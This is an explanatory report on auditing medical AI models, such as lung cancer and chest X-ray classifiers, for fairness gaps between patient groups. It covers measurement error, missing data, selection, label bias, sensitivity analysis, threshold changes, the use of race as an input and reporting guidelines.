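The adjusted ROC curve is most useful when hospitals or scanners shift the scores, or when the programme has not chosen a threshold. Once it has, the adjusted gaps in sensitivity and specificity at that threshold better reflect what patients will experience.

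When data allow, the auditor can run both a weighted comparison and a regression. If weighting leaves a 10-point gap in sensitivity and regression leaves a 2-point gap, the auditor should look for the cause of the difference rather than average the two. The auditor should first check whether a few heavily weighted patients produced the larger gap, then whether the regression fits the prediction model's errors among the oldest patients and heaviest smokers. If neither check explains the difference, the auditor should report both gaps and leave open which is more accurate.

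## Faults in the data that adjustment cannot repair

A weighted comparison and a regression can give the same adjusted gap and both be wrong, because they rely on the same records. Pfohl and colleagues caution that their results mainly apply to data that have no measurement bias and represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model. Medical data often meet neither condition. Smoking histories contain errors, many patients have no recorded BMI, screening rules exclude some people from the data, and doctors miss diagnoses. An auditor can usually find signs of these faults, but correcting them often requires information from outside the dataset.

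### Smoking records that are crude or wrong

Many health records show only whether a person has ever smoked. Suppose an auditor has such records for 2,000 healthy people. The audited model reads chest scans, so its scores also depend on how much each person has smoked.

| Smoking history | Wrongly flagged | A: people | A: false positives | B: people | B: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
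| Never | 5% | 400 | 20 | 600 | 30 |
| Light | 10% | 150 | 15 | 300 | 30 |
| Heavy | 50% | 450 | 225 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 | 110 |

The false positive rate is 26% in group A and 11% in group B, a crude gap of 15 percentage points. People who have never smoked have the same rate in both groups. Among smokers the rates are 40% (240 of 600) and 20% (80 of 400), because most of group A's smokers smoke heavily. Half of the 2,000 people have smoked, so adjusting for the yes-or-no record of smoking leaves a gap of 10 points, while adjusting for the full smoking history would leave no gap. Wide bands of pack-years cause a similar problem, but an auditor who has the exact pack-years can split them into narrower bands.

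More detailed records also leave a gap if they contain errors, even if the errors are equally common in both groups. In the original smoking example, the model wrongly flagged 60% of healthy heavy smokers and 10% of healthy light smokers in both groups, so adjusting for smoking removed the whole 20-point gap. If the records put one person in five in the wrong category, the false positive rates in the two groups become 55% and 42% among people recorded as heavy smokers, and 28% and 15% among people recorded as light smokers. A gap of about 14 points remains after adjustment, although the model still treats people with the same smoking history alike.

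Errors on this scale are realistic. *Estimating Pack-Year Eligibility for Lung Cancer Screening* notes that medical records usually show whether someone smokes, but pack-years are often missing or inaccurate. *Assessing data availability and quality within an electronic health record system* compares records with a questionnaire on which 329 people reported at least 30 pack-years. Only 65 of these people had records detailed enough to classify them. If the questionnaire was right, the records wrongly put 24 of the 65 below the threshold for screening. The opposite error was rarer, affecting 7 of the 131 people with usable records whose questionnaire answers put them below the threshold.

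The same pattern appears in *Cross sectional study to assess the accuracy of electronic health record data*, where 63% of 24 patients said they had smoked for at least 30 years, but the records showed this for only 29%. Questionnaires are imperfect too, and Gaur and colleagues also used self-reported smoking histories for their lung audit.

Even an accurate pack-year total can mislead, because it combines years of smoking and cigarettes per day into one number. A person who smoked 10 cigarettes a day for 40 years has the same 20 pack-years as one who smoked 40 a day for 10 years. *Pack-Year Smoking History* (Potter, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that years of smoking are more strongly associated with lung cancer than cigarettes per day. In its data from the southern United States, Black patients with lung cancer had typically smoked 12 cigarettes a day for 43 years, and White patients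 20 a day for 45 years.

Smoking 12 cigarettes a day for 43 years comes to about 26 pack-years, a total that someone smoking 20 a day would reach in 26 years. Matching on pack-years would therefore tend to pair Black people with White people who had smoked for a much shorter time, and the Black members of the pairs would probably have more cancer. An auditor could mistake this for a racial difference in the effect of smoking. Matching on years and daily cigarettes separately avoids the problem.

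BMI can also be wrong when people report their own height and weight. A person who is 170 cm tall and weighs 88 kg has a BMI of 30.4, but if they report 172 cm and 85 kg, their recorded BMI is 28.7. If nurses measured everyone in one group while people in the other group reported their own height and weight, matching on recorded BMI would pair people whose true BMIs differ.

### When one group's records are worse

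Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history, which doctors use to decide who needs early screening. They followed 77,836 adults for ten years and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer. About 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of White participants developed the disease, but only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of White participants. Black participants were also more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%).

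A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98). A model that did not use race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the effect of family history differ by race, calibration improved in both groups. Black participants then made up 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. Overall AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so an auditor who checked AUROC alone would hardly have noticed the problem.

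Underreporting by Black participants is unlikely to be the main cause, though Zink and colleagues regard it as an important one. If a family history really raised risk by 74% in both groups, and 12% of Black participants had one but half of those didn't report it, the people who reported it would still have 1.74 times the risk of people without one. Those who didn't report it would make up about 6% of the comparison group, the people reporting no family history, and would raise its average risk by only 5%. The ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.66, still far from 0.98.

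The rest would have to come from mistaken reports of family history, a real difference in its effect, or chance. The confidence intervals run from 0.72 to 1.29 for Black participants and from 1.25 to 2.38 for White participants, so the true difference could be much smaller than the estimated one. Whatever the cause, an auditor who matched on reported family history would not be comparing people with equal risk.

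An established risk factor that predicts disease in one group but not in another is therefore a warning sign of faulty data. So are frequent "don't know" answers and an unusual number of people recorded as smoking exactly 20 cigarettes a day. The auditor can check the records by taking a random sample from each group, asking detailed questions about smoking, measuring height and weight, and comparing the results with what was recorded. A test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can reveal recent smoking but not how much someone smoked 20 years ago. The auditor can then estimate the error rate in each group, repeat the adjustment using those estimates, and see how much the gap changes.

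### Dropping patients with no recorded BMI

Auditors who adjust for BMI often leave out patients whose BMI is missing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset in the earlier audits. BMI was available for 70.4% of the patients but 78.7% of the images, so patients with a recorded BMI had about 4.3 images each and the others about 2.7. Patients who are imaged more often are typically sicker, so dropping those without a BMI would leave a sicker population than the hospital treats.

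Excluding patients with no recorded BMI can change a gap between groups even if BMI is unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose a model detects disease in 80% of sick patients who visit the hospital often and 50% of those who visit rarely. Staff have recorded BMI for 90% of the frequent visitors and 30% of the others.

| Sick patients | A: frequent | A: rare | B: frequent | B: rare | A: sensitivity | B: sensitivity | Gap (points) |
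|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 74.0% | 65.0% | 9.0 |
| BMI recorded | 720 | 60 | 450 | 150 | 77.7% | 72.5% | 5.2 |

Excluding patients with no recorded BMI reduces the gap from 9 points to 5 before the auditor has adjusted for anything. Adjusting for BMI would then leave it at about 5 points, and an auditor who compared that figure with the original 9 would wrongly conclude that BMI explained almost half the gap. The auditor should therefore recalculate the crude gap using only the patients with a recorded BMI. A large change from the original crude gap is a sign that excluding the other patients has affected the result.

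In the example, the auditor can restore the original mix and the 9-point gap by weighting the patients who have a recorded BMI, counting each frequent visitor 1/0.9 times and each rare visitor 1/0.3 times. The auditor can instead use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing BMI several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the record, then combines the results. Both methods assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of having a BMI on record does not depend on the BMI itself. This assumption fails if nurses mostly weigh patients who look very heavy or very thin. The auditor can then repeat the analysis with the imputed values set, say, three units higher or lower to see whether the conclusion changes.

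The way a variable is defined can also hide missing data. Kim and colleagues treated a patient as free of a condition if no hospital admission had produced a diagnosis code for it, so these variables, including smoking history, had no missing values. Removing information about smoking history from the models' representations of the images lowered AUROC by less than 0.001, but this is weak evidence that smoking doesn't affect the models, because a smoker without a code counted as a non-smoker.

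Smoking data can have much larger gaps than BMI data. *Lung cancer screening completion rates and neighborhood disadvantage among primary care patients* reports that so much smoking data was missing that the researchers could not determine who was eligible for screening. In *Efficacy of Digital Outreach Strategies for Collecting Smoking Data*, 18% of one set of charts and 43% of another contained complete smoking histories. Most people who answered a survey gave complete histories (31 of 35 in one survey and 176 of 191 in the other), although a few could not remember or gave extreme values. A survey can fill many gaps, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

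### Screening rules and who enters the data

An audit can include only people who had a scan, and in the United States, who gets scanned depends largely on smoking. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of experts, sets the most widely used criteria. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) recommends yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. The 2013 rule set the minimums at age 55 and 30 pack-years, much like the National Lung Screening Trial.

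Three studies calculated how many current and former smokers who developed lung cancer would have qualified for screening. *Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers* (Aldrich and colleagues, 2019) tested the 2013 rule in the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly low-income adults at community health centres. Potter and colleagues later tested the 2021 rule in the same cohort. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Lung Cancer Screening by the 2021 USPSTF* (Aredo, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used a different cohort with 5,900 cases.

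| Study | Rule | Black patients eligible | White patients eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich and colleagues | 2013 | 32% | 56% |
| Potter and colleagues | 2021 | 58% | 74% |
| Aredo and colleagues | 2021 | 38% | 50% |
| Potter and colleagues | 2021, with 20 years of smoking instead of 20 pack-years | 85% | 82% |

The 2021 rule narrowed the racial gap but did not close it. Potter and colleagues' proposal to count years of smoking would close it, but specificity would fall from 64% to 29% for Black participants and from 50% to 39% for White participants. Aredo and colleagues found that selecting people by a PLCOm2012 risk of at least 1.51% would reduce the gap between White and African American patients from 11 points to 5, but increase the gap between White and Latino patients from 12 points to 29. Noguchi (2026), in *Advocates fight for expanded lung cancer screening guidelines*, reports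 on campaigners who want the rules to include family history and exposure to radon, a radioactive gas.

A restriction on smoking alone limits whom an audit covers, but it does not necessarily distort comparisons between the people who remain. Black patients with lung cancer in the southern cohort had a median of 25 pack-years, so more than half could not have joined the national trial. An audit of the trial's scans therefore reveals little about how a model works for people like them, but it can still show whether the model treats Black and White people with 40 pack-years alike. Pfohl and colleagues show that if entry to a dataset depends only on factors that the model uses, the best model for that dataset is also right for people outside it with the same values of those factors, although its overall sensitivity and AUROC may differ.

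Selection is more harmful when it also depends on the disease. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, healthy people in both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, while sick people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people with identical risk factors and a true risk of 20%. The data would include 100 sick and 640 healthy people from the first group, so its apparent risk would be 13.5%. The second group would contribute 50 sick and 640 healthy people, so its apparent risk would be 7.2%.

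A model that correctly predicted 20% for everyone would seem to overestimate risk, especially in the second group. A model trained on these data with group as an input would predict 13.5% and 7.2% and pass a calibration test, but it would underestimate the risk of both groups. Matching cannot help, because everyone in the example already has the same risk factors. Sensitivity and specificity would be correct within each group as long as a patient's score did not affect their chance of entering the data. The auditor would therefore see equal error rates but unequal calibration, which also happens when a disease really is more common in one group. The auditor would need outside information about disease rates to tell which explanation is right.

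Selection on another cause or sign of disease can have similar effects. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 light smokers. In each group, 100 people have a persistent cough and a 5% risk of cancer, and the other 900 have a 1% risk, so the average risk is 1.4%. Doctors scan every light smoker in group A but only those with a cough in group B. A model that predicts 1.4% for all light smokers will seem accurate in group A but seem to underestimate risk by a factor of more than three in group B. The lung audit may have had a similar problem, since it used scans of people with visible nodules, which can be an early sign of cancer.

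The auditor can look for selection by comparing the dataset with a cancer registry or a broader cohort at the same ages and levels of smoking. Unusually high rates of cancer, cough or family history among light smokers suggest that doctors chose whom to scan for reasons other than smoking. If the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the dataset, weighting can correct for the selection. In the simulated example, dividing the counts of sick people by 0.5 and 0.25 and the counts of healthy people by 0.8 restores the true risk of 20%.

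Testing the model on a less selected population is often better. Feng and colleagues combined cohorts that included smokers whether or not they qualified for screening. HealthDay's *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that 11 of the 16 models in that study predicted fewer than three cancers for every four that occurred in Black participants. An audit restricted to heavy smokers might have missed much of this error.

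### Diagnoses that are missing more often in one group

Adjusting for smoking or age does not remove label bias, which is unequal error in recorded outcomes. Bernhardt and colleagues called this annotation shift. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 heavy smokers of the same age, 100 of whom have cancer. In each group, the model flags 80 of the people with cancer and 270 of those without it. Doctors diagnose every cancer in group A but miss some in group B.

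| Group | Recorded cancers | Recorded cancers flagged | Apparent sensitivity | Recorded cancer among flagged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 23% |
| B, if doctors miss 30 cancers at random | 70 | 56 | 80% | 16% |
| B, if doctors miss all 20 unflagged cancers | 80 | 80 | 100% | 23% |

Suppose a model works equally well in two groups, but doctors miss more cancers in group B. If they miss them at random, the model appears to exaggerate risk in group B. An auditor might then recommend lowering that group's scores, which would reduce scans in a group whose cancers doctors already miss. If doctors instead find only the cancers that the model flags, perhaps because nobody else has a scan, the model appears to catch every cancer in group B. These false differences between the groups could appear at every level of smoking and age, so adjusting for those factors may not remove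 them.

The best-known case of label bias involved an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's future care, which its users treated as a measure of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients who had the same score and similar costs. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* explains that the algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, and some did not qualify for extra care despite being in worse health. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the difference in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black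 share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit that used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $3,000 of care a year in group A and $2,000 in group B, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly admits people in group A if they have at least four illnesses, but people in group B only if they have at least six. The audit would find no error in either group, and matching patients on age, smoking and BMI would not change that, because the model predicts every patient's cost correctly. The auditor can find the problem only by replacing cost with a measure of health, such as the number of illnesses.

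Signs of label bias include a group having few recorded cases but many deaths from the disease, being tested less often, or usually having more advanced disease at diagnosis. Potter and colleagues note that Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to have advanced lung cancer at diagnosis. This is a reason to check whether the records in a particular dataset are worse for Black patients, though it does not prove that they are.

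The auditor can ask specialists to re-examine a random sample from each group without seeing the original diagnosis or the patient's group. The sample must include people whom the model did not flag. The auditor can also repeat the audit with an outcome that depends less on access to care, such as death from lung cancer. Potter and colleagues used state cancer registries and national death records, which should include some cancers that a single hospital would miss.

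### Testing for unrecorded factors

An auditor cannot adjust for a factor that nobody recorded, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the gap. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. For a yes-or-no factor that changes the error rate by the same amount in both groups, the calculation is:

contribution to the gap = difference in how common the factor is × difference in error rate with and without it

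In the earlier example, dusty work was 30 percentage points more common among men and raised the false positive rate by 40 points, so it accounted for the whole 12-point gap (0.30 × 40 = 12).

By the same formula, a factor 30 points more common among men with cancer than among women with cancer would have to lower sensitivity by 43 points to explain Sybil's 13-point gap in sensitivity between women and men. That is a large effect, given that smoking hardly affected sensitivity in men. But a factor as unevenly distributed between men and women as height would need to lower sensitivity by only about 18 points, so some aspect of body size remains a possible explanation.

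VanderWeele and Ding proposed a summary of this kind of calculation in 2017, called the E-value. For a ratio of error rates RR, it is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Sybil missed 47% of men's cancers and 34% of women's, a ratio of 1.38, so E is about 2.1. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole ratio if it were 2.1 times as common in men and made a miss 2.1 times as likely. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The auditor should also calculate E for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, since a factor too weak to explain the whole gap might still make it statistically insignificant. E has no fixed threshold, and is most useful when compared with the strength of the same associations for factors that the auditor did record.

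An auditor can also calculate how many diagnoses doctors would have to miss to explain a difference between groups. If a model predicts a 10% risk in both groups but the records show disease in 10% of one and 7% of the other, doctors would have to miss 30% of the second group's cases for the model to be right in both. If specialists re-examine a sample of the second group and find that doctors missed only 5% of cases, missed diagnoses cannot explain most of the difference.

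A simpler approach is to repeat the analysis under different assumptions. Zink and colleagues added education, income and health insurance to their comparison, tried other definitions of colorectal cancer, and treated people who answered "don't know" first as a separate group and then as part of the group that reported a family history. Family history remained more predictive for White participants each time. This makes the result more credible, but it does not test for causes that the study did not record.

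An adjusted gap of zero needs the same scrutiny, because an unrecorded factor can cancel out a real difference in how the model treats the groups. Small gaps are the easiest to create or hide in this way. For example, a factor that is 15 percentage points more common in one group and raises the error rate by 20 percentage points can create or hide a gap of 3 percentage points.

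## Acting on the result and reporting it

Suppose an auditor has checked the records and trusts them enough to compare how a scan-based lung cancer model performs in two groups. The table covers only people with cancer. Group B has more light smokers than group A, and the model finds light smokers' cancers less often.

| Pack-years | A: cancers | A: found | B: cancers | B: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
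| Under 30 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 120 | 54 (45%) |
| 30–55 | 140 | 98 (70%) | 50 | 33 (66%) |
| More than 55 | 160 | 136 (85%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Total | 400 | 284 (71%) | 200 | 111 (55.5%) |

The crude gap in sensitivity is 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 24). If group A had group B's smoking mix, its sensitivity would be 60%, which leaves an adjusted gap of about 5 points (−4 to 14).

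### What each outcome supports

In this example, smoking accounts for about 11 points of the 15.5-point gap, and the programme can act on that part before anyone knows what causes the rest.

The remaining 5 points are inconclusive, because the true figure could be zero or almost as large as the crude gap. With a tolerance margin of 5 points, the auditor cannot conclude that the groups are equal or that they differ. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many cancers. Until then, the auditor should report that smoking explains most of the gap and that the data cannot show whether the rest is a real difference.

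If the gap had closed, with a narrow interval around zero, the auditor could say that the model finds cancer equally often in both groups among people who have smoked the same amount. The scores could be wrong for both groups, so the calibration check is still necessary.

A gap that persists may come from the model, its training data, the recorded diagnoses or an unrecorded factor. The diagnoses are worth checking first, because retraining the model on faulty diagnoses would teach it the same mistakes, and a new threshold based on them would also be wrong.

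If a gap grows after adjustment, the mix of patients was partly hiding it. Before blaming the model, the auditor should look for a second factor that works in the opposite direction, as smoking did in the example of people who left school early. If there is none, the larger figure indicates how wide the gap could become when the programme enrols a more even mix of people.

### When the gap closes but the harm remains

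In the example, the programme misses 45% of the cancers in group B and 29% of those in group A, a difference due mostly to smoking. The model finds only about half of light smokers' cancers in either group, so the programme should check whether its threshold and follow-up suit light smokers.

Suppose the programme offers every light smoker with a negative result another scan a year later, and the second scan finds half of the missed cancers. The programme would then miss 91 of 400 cancers in group A (23%) and 56 of 200 in group B (28%). The crude gap would fall from 15.5 points to about 5, even though the new rule depends on smoking, not group. The drawbacks are that many healthy light smokers would have a second scan and some of the cancers would have grown in the meantime.

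### A fault in the ranking or in the threshold

When a gap persists, the remedy depends on whether the model ranks one group's patients badly or gives that group lower or higher scores overall. Fixing poor ranking requires better information or a better model. If the model ranks patients equally well in both groups and only the level of the scores differs, changing the threshold may be enough.

Lotfinia and colleagues designed their study of 117 chest X-ray models to separate these two problems. They took nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and, without changing them, fitted a logistic regression to each one's output for each of 13 findings. They gave each model a single threshold, set to detect 80% of the images with the finding in a separate validation set.

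Racial gaps in AUROC were significant in 40 models when the researchers pooled the hospitals, but in none within either hospital. They then compared racial groups within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band, and averaged the gaps. The false positive rate still differed significantly in 88 of the 117 models, compared with 114 when they held only the hospital constant. Smaller groups make significance harder to reach, so view and age may explain even less of the gap than the fall from 114 to 88 suggests.

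Age seems to explain most of the insurance gap but little of the racial one. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group but only 28% in the Medicaid group. The false positive rate differed significantly by insurance in 116 models when patients were compared within hospitals, but in only 18 when they were compared within age bands. The median gap fell only from 8.9 points to 6.3, but the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4 because the groups were smaller.

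The racial group with the fewest false positives often had the most missed findings. In the Boston hospital, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding when the patient was Hispanic and 28% when the patient was White. It detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Lower scores overall for Hispanic patients would produce this pattern, because the shared threshold would then be stricter for them.

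The evidence is strong for unequal false positive rates but weaker for equal ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues report a critical value for each test, which is roughly the smallest gap that would have counted as significant before correction for multiple tests. With hospital, view and age all held equal, the median critical value for AUROC was 0.143, so a model could rank one group considerably worse without the test detecting it. Gaps in sensitivity were also not significant in either hospital, so the evidence of a trade-off comes from a pattern across models that share the same patients.

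### Changing thresholds

Changing the threshold does not require retraining the model, but it adds no new information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays of young Hispanic patients show a finding. At the rates above, the model would detect 25 of them and raise 124 false alarms. If it ranks these patients as well as it ranks White patients, a lower threshold could match the White rates, detecting 35 findings and raising 266 false alarms. That is about 14 more false alarms for each extra finding. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the finding, since missing a collapsed lung is much worse than missing an old fracture.

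The programme can sometimes set thresholds according to something other than race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter (2024), who reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Hospitals usually take one view with the patient standing and the other at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, so the two views can differ both in how the image looks and in how likely the patient is to have disease.

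Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients on bedside X-rays and 30% on standing ones, whatever their race. Among sick patients, bedside X-rays make up 80% of the X-rays in group A and 40% in group B, so the model misses 14% of sick patients in group A and 22% in group B. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each view so that the model misses 18% on both. Both groups would then have a miss rate of 18%, which is an improvement for group B but worse for group A. The hospital could avoid making group A worse off by lowering only the threshold for standing X-rays until the model misses 10% there too, but this would cause more false alarms.

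Calibration helps to show whether a separate threshold for a group corrects an error. If people in group B with a score of 5% actually have a 10% risk, treating them like people in group A with a score of 10% gives the same care to people at the same risk. If the scores are accurate in both groups, separate thresholds have the same drawback as in the diabetes example. Lotfinia and colleagues compared AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rates, which cannot show whether the scores are accurate in each group, and they did not test any new thresholds.

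### Adding information, patients or training

If an unrecorded factor such as dusty work explains the gap, the developer can add it to the model. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* gives the example of the American Heart Association, which removed race from its heart disease risk equations and turned to factors such as kidney disease, blood sugar control and neighbourhood deprivation. A Singaporean score still uses ethnicity.

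A new input improves predictions only for patients whose doctors record it. If clinics ask 90% of one group about dusty work and 40% of the other, the first group will benefit more, and the gap between the groups could widen.

Collecting more cases helps when an audit is inconclusive or the model was trained on too few patients from one group, but it can be slow. The lung audit had 28 cancer scans from Black participants, and estimating a sensitivity of about 40% to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 90 cancers. If 2% of smokers develop cancer within six years, a new study would have to follow about 4,500 Black smokers for that long. Pooling existing records from several hospitals is quicker, but the auditor must then compare groups within each hospital.

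Retraining is a reasonable choice when the model ranks patients within one group poorly. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough. Small hospitals often won't have enough data, especially for minority groups. Retraining also changes everyone's scores, so the auditor has to repeat the whole audit.

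More balanced data do not always help. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, the median racial gap in false positives was 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for encoders trained on the hospital's usual mix. Even an encoder with random weights had a gap of 9.3 points, which suggests that the encoder was not the source. However, the researchers fitted the final classifiers to the usual mix in every case, so balancing the classifiers' training data might still help.

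Regulation adds to the burden of retraining. In the United States, changing a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can reduce this burden with a predetermined change control plan, which describes updates in advance. The company then does not need a new application for each update the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A developer that already knows its training data include few Black patients has good reason to put retraining in the plan.

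### Race as an input

Adding race to a model has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each race, because either can lead to different decisions for two patients whose records are otherwise identical. Whether to do either depends on how much race still improves predictions once the model includes smoking, age and BMI.

The argument for including race is that predictions otherwise follow the majority. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* reports that removing race from a lung screening model made it underestimate African Americans' risk of dying from lung cancer, which could exclude many who would benefit from a scan. But the model also uses race to estimate life expectancy. Some African Americans narrowly missed the screening threshold because the model predicted, based on their race, that they would die sooner of other causes and so gain less from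 screening. The study therefore proposes a rule that keeps the accurate predictions but lets these people qualify.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters for decisions by comparing three established American risk models with versions that ignored race. The lung cancer model already included smoking history, age, BMI, education and family history. For the version without race, they calculated each person's risk as if the person belonged to each of four racial groups in turn, then took an average weighted by each group's share of people with the same other risk factors.

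| Disease | Threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Gain from adding race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small even though the versions without race were badly calibrated for some groups. Most people's risk is too far from the threshold for including race to change the decision, and those whose decision does change are close to the point where benefits and harms balance. For lung cancer, the figures imply that these people's risk was on average only about a third of a percentage point from the threshold.

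The result changes when care is scarce. If only people with a risk above 12% could get statins, adding race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. The people whose treatment decisions change would then have a risk well above 7.5%, so missing out on statins would harm them more.

Coots and colleagues assumed that the models that included race were correct, and warn that using race could make matters worse if there is label bias.

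Critics also object to using race in prediction models at all. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four of their arguments: race is a social category, not a biological one; nobody has established that it causes the disease; using it may worsen inequalities; and many people find its use offensive. The paper sides with economists who question these arguments. The economists are right that a factor can improve a prediction without being biological or a cause of the disease. The objections about inequality and offense are harder to dismiss. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes spending half an hour building a patient's trust, only to reach the heart risk calculator's question about whether the patient was "Black, White, or other".

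A developer should first try to measure the factors that race may be a proxy for. *A systematic review of guidelines for the use of race* (2022) found that many recommendations on statistical methods were to account for factors such as racism, income, education and pollution. If race still improves the predictions, the figures from Coots and colleagues suggest that including it in an ordinary screening decision usually brings little benefit, which a modest loss of trust could outweigh. The case for including it is much stronger when a programme has to ration scans or treatment, provided the diagnoses are reliable.

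### What the guidelines ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) contains the main checklist for studies of prediction models, with 27 items divided into 52 parts. Researchers following it should report performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals, and describe differences between demographic groups in predictors, outcomes and missing data. They should also say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups, and describe any recalibration for a particular group. The main checklist does not include an adjusted gap, but Collins and colleagues describe their recommendations as a minimum, so an auditor can follow them and also report one.

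*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets developed with contributors from 58 countries. Under the 18 recommendations on documentation, dataset creators should describe which groups a dataset contains, how missing data differ between them, and whether measurement quality also differs. An auditor needs this information to make an adjusted comparison, which is a separate step.

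FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. It encourages companies to collect evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages "similarly". "Similarly" could mean equal sensitivity in each group as a whole or equal sensitivity among comparable patients, and the example at the start of this section shows how much the two can differ.

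### A reporting template

The following entries would let a reader check the example audit. The figures for missing data and calibration are made up, like the rest.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity at the programme's threshold |
| Crude gap | 15.5 points (95% interval 7 to 24) |
| Adjusted gap | 5 points (−4 to 14), at group B's smoking mix |
| Reason for adjusting | Smoking is a legitimate reason to offer a scan, and the model finds fewer cancers in light smokers |
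| Factors considered but not used | Dusty work, which nobody recorded |
| Smoking mix among people with cancer | Under 30 pack-years: 25% of A, 60% of B; 30–55: 35% and 25%; more than 55: 40% and 15% |
| Cancers per stratum | A: 100, 140, 160; B: 120, 50, 30 |
| Missing data | Pack-years missing for 17 of 417 cancers in A and 27 of 227 in B; crude gap with these people included, 16 points |
| Expected cancers divided by observed | A: 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07); B: 0.90 (0.78 to 1.03) |
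| Decision | Offer light smokers a second scan after a year; collect more cancers from both groups before judging the remaining gap |

The auditor should fill in a second table for specificity, using the smoking mix of people without cancer, and note in both tables whether the intervals were calculated with patients or images as the independent unit. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the racial labels at random, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that counted every image separately found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced that to 5%, the expected rate.
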